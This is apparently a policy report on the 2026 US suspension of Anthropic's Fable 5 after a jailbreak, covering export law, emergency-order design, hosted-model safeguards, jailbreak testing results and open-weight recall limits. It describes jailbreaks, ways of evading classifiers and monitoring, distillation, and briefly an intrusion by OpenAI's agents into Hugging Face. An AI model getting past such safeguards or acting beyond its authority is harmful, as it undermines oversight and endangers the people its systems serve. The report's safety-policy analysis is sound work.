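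### The "is informed" letter and the deemed-export rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can privately notify a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need, and BIS has used such letters to restrict sales of AI chips to China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

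The regulations cited in the letter are poorly suited to the restriction it imposed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a specific set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country and identified no such use. Commerce also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that provision.

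Commerce needed the deemed-export rule to reach people inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A familiar example is showing secret blueprints to a visiting engineer. Whether sending a prompt to Fable 5 is comparable depends on what the government is trying to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to it.

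The weights are the easiest part to bring under export law because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who work with the files, not ordinary users.

Model outputs are a more promising basis for the order. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer containing such information could itself be an export. This would support an order to block such answers to foreigners, but not obviously one that cut them off from a model used mostly to write emails and fix spreadsheets. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular outputs.

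Control of access is the broadest theory and has the least support in existing rules. A user sends and receives text without seeing the weights or the code. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them, so that access gradually gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

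Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court has decided the question. Anthropic negotiated and did not sue. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

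Congress had already started to fill the gap. US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that export law covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that this could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. As of June 2026, the House bill's last recorded action was its arrival in the Senate on 13 January, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

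The bill would give Commerce a much firmer basis for a future order like the one in June, but it would give little protection to the company that receives the order. It sets no standard of evidence for the Secretary's determination, no notice period and no time limit. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but a private letter to one company is arguably not a regulation.

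### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own warning that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 therefore kept the public from a dangerous ability, and Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, showed that it could get past them. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that it then acted reluctantly. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's account in full. Kessler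 later testified that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

The administration also had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The company had given Mythos to about 50 organisations outside the administration's approved list, and officials suspected one recipient, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

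On this view, acting quickly was sensible because a mistaken shutdown interrupts service for some weeks, while a mistaken delay could let someone break into a bank. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless describes the conservative approach as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak did not unlock the dangerous ability. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after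 Anthropic shared it with her, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. Government testers, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. This testing did not rule out narrow jailbreaks, which every model has. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody could launch a new frontier model if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

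Anthropic has the better technical argument on the public evidence, though partly because the government has published no evidence of its own. The company's tests show that other models could do what Amazon demonstrated, but they are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got from the same method. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws. The company did not mention the exploit code until 18 days later.

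Anthropic's response to the warning is harder to defend. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. With 90 minutes to respond, it was reasonable to ask for details, but the company could have blocked more cybersecurity requests while it waited. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi doubted the government's case but warned against assuming that the company will be right next time.

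### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system used as a filter. Anthropic trained it with the government's help to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms in ordinary programming work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 had become more restrictive.

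Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with staff to help test both. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will provide teams and computing power for joint research, and it will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

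Finally, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these.

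It is unclear which of these measures persuaded Commerce. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick referred to "significant progress" and a commitment on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, or the list of approved organisations, at any time.

### Hours to withdraw, weeks to restore

Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within five hours of receiving the letter, which shows how fast runtime control can be. No government could do that to published weights. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model marketed with a promise of access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, treat that release as a response to the order. But Z.ai must have trained the model beforehand, so the order may have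 shaped the marketing but is unlikely to have prompted Z.ai to build the model.

Fable 5 had been public for three days, so even a fast shutdown could not undo what users had already learned from it or made with it. Restoring the service took more than two weeks.

Whether the shutdown made anyone safer is disputed. The other models that could do what Amazon had demonstrated stayed online, so an attacker who wanted only that could switch to one of them. Defenders lost a better tool. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris argued that any fix would also make the model less useful for defence, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

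The best argument that the shutdown helped is that the government could not be sure on 12 June that the jailbreak went no further. The shutdown removed that uncertainty while both sides investigated. But Anthropic could have trained its new classifier with the model running, and nobody has published evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack.

### Drafting a better order

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped Commerce in June, because a jailbreak that testers find and report is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The June order is a good guide to what a separate power over imminent risk should contain.

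Such a power should begin with a standard of evidence. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could disagree about whether the same bypass was serious because no rule defined "serious". A drafter could require a written finding that the bypass gives users a specified dangerous ability, that government testers have reproduced that ability, and that the bypass adds marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. In their letter, the House members ask for much of this, including whether other public models had the same capability. But comparison with other models shouldn't be the only test, because if every company may match the riskiest model on the market, the accepted level of risk can only rise.

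Notice has to include the evidence, because a company can't fix a fault within 90 minutes if nobody will describe it. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a 72-hour emergency review of the specific claim, followed by a temporary order and a written determination within 30 days. Three days is a long time if the threat is real, so the rule could allow an immediate but narrow measure during the review, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

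Rasser also proposes matching the remedy to the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on deployment, narrower access, more logging |
| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

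This would have given officials more choices in June, but it would not have ended the argument, because Anthropic would have placed Amazon's finding in the first row and Sacks in one of the last two. The table is useful only with an evidence standard and someone independent to apply it.

A rule that treats users differently by nationality needs identity checks before anyone issues an order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data. Collecting this data from every user would be a serious intrusion, and it would not stop an American from forwarding the answers abroad. For most jailbreaks, a drafter would do better to restrict the dangerous function for everyone and then reopen it to vetted organisations, which is roughly how Mythos 5 returned to service.

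Review should not depend on the official who issued the order or on a customer willing to sue. Rasser would have orders lapse when the government misses a deadline, and would let courts review them. But his 30-day limit is long. Counted from 12 June, it would have allowed Fable 5 to stay offline until 12 July, longer than it did. A weekly check on whether the restriction is still necessary would put more pressure on both sides.

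The order should also include the conditions for ending it. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no conditions for lifting the requirement, so Anthropic had to learn them through negotiation. A better order might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique in a set share of government-run trials, and given the government a few days to run them. Anthropic and the government would then have negotiated promises about future models and research partnerships separately, with the service back online.

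## Controlling who uses a hosted model and for what

The June order left Anthropic with a choice between serving everyone and serving nobody. A host normally has finer controls. It can check who is asking, limit dangerous capabilities to approved users, filter requests and answers, and act against accounts that misuse the service.

A regulator can require any of these controls, but an inspector can enforce the rule only if the control leaves a record. The table lists a suggested rule and record for each control, in the order the controls apply to a request.

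| Control | What a rule could require | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location checks | Stronger checks for riskier abilities | Date, method and result of each check |
| Eligibility | Written criteria, named users, an expiry date | Application, evidence, approver, renewals |
| Input and output classifiers | Tests for misses and false alarms after every change; notice to blocked users | Classifier version, test results, number of blocks and successful appeals |
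| Rate limits | One cap for all linked accounts | Settings, exceptions, times the cap applied |
| Logging | A fixed period, limited purposes, deletion on time | Logs of staff access and of deletions |
| Review across accounts | A deadline for examining serious alerts | Alert, reviewer, decision, time taken |
| Suspension and reporting | Reasons, an appeal, a deadline for telling the authorities | Case file and copy of the report |

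### Who is asking

A host can verify its users' identities by asking for documents. According to PixelMind AI, the privacy policy Anthropic revised during the June dispute has allowed the company since 8 July to collect an image of a government identity document, including the ID number and date of birth. This check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A sensible rule would require documents only when a user wants a sensitive ability, and would let the host keep the result of the check and delete the image.

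Under export law, whether a host may give someone controlled military data depends on the person's nationality and location, so identity matters even for an ordinary chatbot. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four US developers. In response to plain questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The article argues that the host is the exporter and could be liable even if a user tricked the model. It also warns that no host could meet a zero-failure rule, and recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

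The same article's more practical suggestion is that a regulator could require an AI developer to have a technology control plan for its own staff, who may use models before the safeguards are in place. Universities and defence companies already follow such plans, which combine staff screening, logging, training and audits.

### Vetted access to cyber abilities

Once a provider knows who a user is, it must still decide what that user should be able to do. Anthropic grants permission one ability at a time. It gave Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. OpenAI took a similar approach to its Astra model, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes as the first it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A small group of testers would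 get the advanced cyber abilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

A host can also offer a dangerous ability through a narrow product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, all enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers get much of the defensive benefit without being able to prompt the model freely.

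Vetted access has helped developers find and fix software flaws. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reported in Transformer that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found with an earlier Mythos model. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97, about 6%. Krikorian concludes that there are too few people to sort and fix the flaws. Access programmes would therefore do more good if they included help for the volunteers who maintain this software.

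An approved organisation can still have unsafe users, because an employee can misuse their access and a thief can steal a password. An approval should therefore name the people who may use the ability and the systems they may test, and it should expire. Treating small organisations fairly is harder. A bank has staff who can complete an application, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no such help, so a regulator should ask hosts to publish how many applicants of each type they accept and how long decisions take.

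### Filtering requests and answers

For everyone else, Fable 5.1 uses classifiers to screen requests in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged conversations, so the check that needs more compute runs on a small part of the traffic. The two results together determine whether a request is blocked.

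After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to distinguish:

- Prohibited use, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power station, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), which they block until Anthropic has better ways to confine it to trusted users.
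- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, which they often allow but still block in a large fraction of cases.
- Benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and responding to an attack, which they should allow.

Anthropic blocks much of the third category on purpose and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only fairly harmless material. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

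The effect of a block depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the programming interface, the default is a refusal with a reason, according to Anthropic, and developers can switch on the fallback to Opus 4.8. A rule that requires notice to users should cover both routes, because a developer's software may receive the refusal and never show it to the user.

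### The arithmetic of false alarms

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones will stop 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

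In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. Then:

legitimate requests blocked per harmful one stopped = f(1 − p) ÷ (t × p)

Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ratio from 105 to about 10.5. Catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, with the false alarm rate still at 1%, lowers it only to 101.

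The formula also shows how many more legitimate requests a service blocks when it widens its safety margin. Suppose that catching 99% of harmful requests means wrongly blocking 5% of legitimate ones. The service then stops four more harmful requests a day and blocks 39,996 more legitimate ones, or nearly 10,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. This may be worth it if the four requests would have helped someone make a virus, but it is hardly worth it if they would have found a software flaw that any scanner can find.

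Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be used in the formula, because a session can contain many requests and the 5% includes correct blocks. A regulator should ask for false-alarm rates per request for each type of work. An average across all users would hide the burden on security staff and biologists, whose ordinary work most resembles misuse.

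### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it had to send real attack commands and exploit code to a model to analyse the attack. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the safeguards on hosted frontier models hindered the analysis because the companies running them could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

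AI agents using the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. The company also kept sensitive data on its own machines.

Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 list incident response and the analysis of logs and malware as benign, so a classifier that blocks them is making an error. This error is hard to avoid when the classifier has only the text, because the log of an attack contains the attacker's commands. Vetted access establishes who sent the log, but a company in the middle of a break-in cannot wait for approval. A regulator could require hosts of the most capable models to register incident-response teams in advance and staff a 24-hour emergency line. Some victims would still prefer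 to run a model themselves, because the evidence from a break-in contains passwords and customer data.

### Rate limits, logs and 30-day retention

A rate limit caps how much a user can request in a given time. It hinders attacks that need many attempts, but not those that work with a single well-chosen question. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent a model thousands of automated prompts before its safeguards failed. Users can easily get around a cap on each account by opening more accounts, so hosts need to apply a combined cap to accounts that share a payment card or an organisation.

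An attacker can spread a harmful task across several sessions and accounts so that no single request looks alarming. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from customers who reach the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train on this data, to use it only for safety, to log all staff access to it, and to delete it after that period in almost all cases.

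A thirty-day window would have covered the week OpenAI took to trace the July intrusion to its own agents, but it would cover only part of an attack carried out over several months.

The burden fell on businesses that had previously bought zero data retention, under which the host does not store their prompts. A law firm's prompts can contain privileged material and a drug company's can contain safety reports, and regulations often limit who may see either. Stored prompts can also leak, or a government can demand them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts".

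Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after launch, after enterprises pushed back, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and alerts the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic employees do not have to read any of the data. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retained prompts.

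Letting customers store their own records and receive the alerts works well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, since the alert goes to the suspect. A scheme involving several customers could also be harder to spot if each holds its own records. A regulator could accept customer-held storage on condition that the most serious alerts also go to the host or an independent reviewer.

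Thirty-day retention was still the default in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. While the new system is rolling out, eligible customers can use Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still apply to them, but Anthropic has no stored traffic to search for patterns that develop over time.

### The distillation allegation against Moonshot AI

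Training a rival model by distillation is a good test of review across accounts. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, one of the strongest models in the world by several independent rankings, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

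Uren doubts that distillation fully explains K3. Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people were overstating its importance. Ball's view deserves particular weight because OpenAI would benefit from a finding that its rivals had reached the frontier by copying. But all three are questioning how much distillation helped, and Moonshot could have distilled on a large scale even if most of K3's performance came from its own work.

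Content filters are poorly suited to detecting distillation, because a question about algebra is harmless whether a student or a rival laboratory asks it. The volume and pattern of the questions are more revealing. Fable 5 has a classifier that sends requests suspected of distillation to Opus 4.8, so the rival learns from a weaker model. Limits on linked accounts and checks on who is paying probably matter more. Records from these controls would also let an outsider test an accusation like Kratsios's by showing which accounts belonged together, what they asked for and when. Suspending the accounts stops further collection, but the rival keeps the answers it already has, and if it publishes its model's weights, it passes on whatever the model learned.

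### Suspending accounts and reporting jailbreaks

When a host finds misuse, it should suspend only as much access as needed to stop the harm. If a thief has stolen one employee's credentials, disabling those credentials may be enough, and the rest of the company can keep working. Similarly, when OpenAI's monitor flags that Astra may be about to do something unauthorised, people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may get a chance to review the action. If the task is running through the programming interface, it stops.

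Hosts also need to know which jailbreaks to report. Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score a jailbreak on the four criteria that the company announced in June, and they may then raise the level but never lower it. The score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This jailbreak would have scored high in December 2021, when the flaw was unknown, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

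A regulator could require companies to report any jailbreak at level 3 or above within 24 hours. But companies would be scoring their own failures, and a low score on the first criterion can keep a jailbreak from being reported. Companies should therefore keep enough evidence for a government tester to repeat the scoring, including for jailbreaks below the reporting level.

### How well the safeguards hold

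AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding them is getting harder. The expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

The cyber results are less reassuring. AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent (summarised in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The Star reported in May that AISI took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected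 further testing to find similar ones.

A test from July seems to contradict this. The research group FAR.AI estimated the cost for an attacker to reliably jailbreak four hosted models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the group tried, and that it found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between models.

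The two results are compatible because the testers worked under different conditions. FAR.AI estimated what attacks would cost, and a model that withstands attacks costing up to $14,000 may still fail against someone who spends more. AISI's specialists can have help that no criminal gets. In joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could attack the others separately. AISI's results better indicate what a skilled and well-funded attacker might eventually manage, while FAR.AI's better indicate what would deter an ordinary criminal. Differences in how well models resist attack also matter to a regulator, because an attacker can choose the weakest service with the ability they need.

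No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by its launch, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent the model single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), however, reports that 130 jailbreaks from a different collection of known ones worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June suspension cut the Fable test short, so 11 is a minimum.

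Astra also did better in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, refusing 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model, a check that takes little effort and that a regulator could require of every host. However, a developer that trains against its own test set will tend to do well on it, so outside tests are needed as well.

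Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. A regulator should hold companies to that aim by asking how long a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards and how long the company takes to notice. These tests measure how long the attacker needs. To measure how long the company takes, a regulator could have testers misuse ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team, and record how long the accounts stay open.

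## What runtime rules can still reach once weights are public

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that the White House accused of distilling American models, ran Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing its weights. During that time, Moonshot could have switched K3 off for everyone. Since the weights were published, governments have been able to limit K3's use only partially, through controls on download sites, cloud companies, businesses, payments and chips.

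### Kimi K3 before and after publication

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the best American models. At first people could use K3 only through Moonshot, so an order to slow or stop it had to go to Moonshot, and only the Chinese government could make the company obey. That government could also have told Moonshot to keep the weights private.

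It let the release go ahead. In a speech at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as approval of open models. But Xi also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance the two goals. A week after the speech, Uren wrote that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

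The US government had no power over Moonshot's servers, but it had power over Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. About two days before the release, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown and 230 people waiting. An order that week could have kept the weights off the site and made Moonshot distribute them some other way. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its training software.

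| Order | 16 to 26 July | From 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| China tells Moonshot to stop running K3 | Stops all public use | Stops Moonshot's own service |
| China tells Moonshot not to publish | Keeps the weights private | Too late |
| US tells Hugging Face not to carry K3 | Moonshot has to publish elsewhere | Slows new downloads |
| US tells American clouds not to host K3 | Little effect, since they have no weights to run | Ends hosting by those companies |
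| US bars American firms from buying from Moonshot | Ends most lawful American use | Firms can download K3 or buy from another host |

Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 weights are 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, a speed many offices have. An emergency order issued the morning after the release would have come too late to stop the people who had been waiting for K3 from getting it.

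### Why a recall fails

Recalling an open-weight model such as K3 is harder than recalling a car. Most car owners are on record and want the repair, but nobody keeps a register of who holds K3, and someone who wants the model for an attack has no reason to delete it. Download counts, such as the 3.6 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, give only a rough idea of how far a model has spread because they leave out copies that users pass to each other.

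Copies can also become more dangerous after they leave the developer. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the external filters, and further training can remove the safeguards inside it. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation covers only the version the testers examined. Someone can turn a model that passed into one that would have failed, and nobody has to test the altered version before people use it.

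Altered versions are very common. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025. Toh and Jain write that a substantial share of the models on such sites are adaptations, mixtures or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals. People download these versions, change them and upload them again, and each step makes it harder to tell who made what.

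A recall order can identify a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, and a platform can search for exact copies automatically. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. An order that covers "K3 and all its derivatives" would still apply to altered copies, but someone would have to work out whether an unlabelled file descends from K3. Such an order would also remove a lot of harmless work, such as a version adapted to a minority language. A better order would cover the original and any derivative that keeps the dangerous ability, and would name an agency to decide doubtful cases.

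### Download platforms

An August 2026 Tech Policy Press article argues that mandatory safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them, and that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers. K3 is too large a file to spread that quickly, but Peng is right that a ban would mostly bind people who obey the law.

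A takedown can still be worthwhile because many people who would click a download button will not search for a copy on an unfamiliar site. Some small sites also cannot afford to serve a 1.56-terabyte file to thousands of visitors, although BitTorrent avoids that cost by having downloaders send pieces of the file to each other. A takedown therefore works best against casual users and in the first hours, and does little against a determined group.

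The order should do more than remove a page. It could require the platform to search for re-uploads, keep a sealed copy for investigators, and warn people who already have the file. The platform can warn them only if it knows who they are. A gated download gives it a list of people to notify, which is a good reason to require a gate for the most capable models.

Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States, and observes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This is the closest thing to a working recall, because the Pentagon controls its own computers and can tell its staff to delete a file.

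Part of the legal doubt concerns free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. For a takedown order, a cautious drafter would add written reasons, a narrow description of the files and quick access to a court.

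### Clouds and other hosts

Hosts are a stronger point of control for K3 than for most open models because K3 is so big. Holding the weights in memory takes at least 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which would cost about $500,000 at $25,000 each. The published file is already compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter, so it can't be shrunk much further without making the model worse. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore buy access from a company that runs it.

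Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to models and drop export controls that don't work. A company that hosts K3 has the same controls over its customers as any other host, and if it stops offering the model, its customers lose access the same day.

A cloud company that only rents out machines knows much less. It can see who pays and how many chips they use, but may not know whether the customer is running K3, another model or a weather forecast. A rule should place the full set of duties on companies that sell access to a particular model. It should give companies that rent out machines a lighter duty, such as cutting off a customer when the authorities supply evidence of misuse.

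In September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a blunter measure, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, Sharma reports. Some signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out. But the order would still be disruptive because Chinese open-weight models are widely used. They went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare.

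Liability for all Chinese models would also be a poor safety rule. A customer who loses access to K3 on a filtered American service can switch to an unfiltered one abroad or run a private copy, and then nobody monitors their use. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, a July 2026 commentary, adds that American researchers would be at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models. Liability for failing to run adequate safeguards would avoid these problems and apply equally to an American model with the same abilities.

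No single government can reach every host. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 30 countries had public cloud regions with the kind of chips AI models use. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. American companies run many of the regions abroad, so a US rule could extend well beyond US territory, but a small host with its own machines in another country could ignore it.

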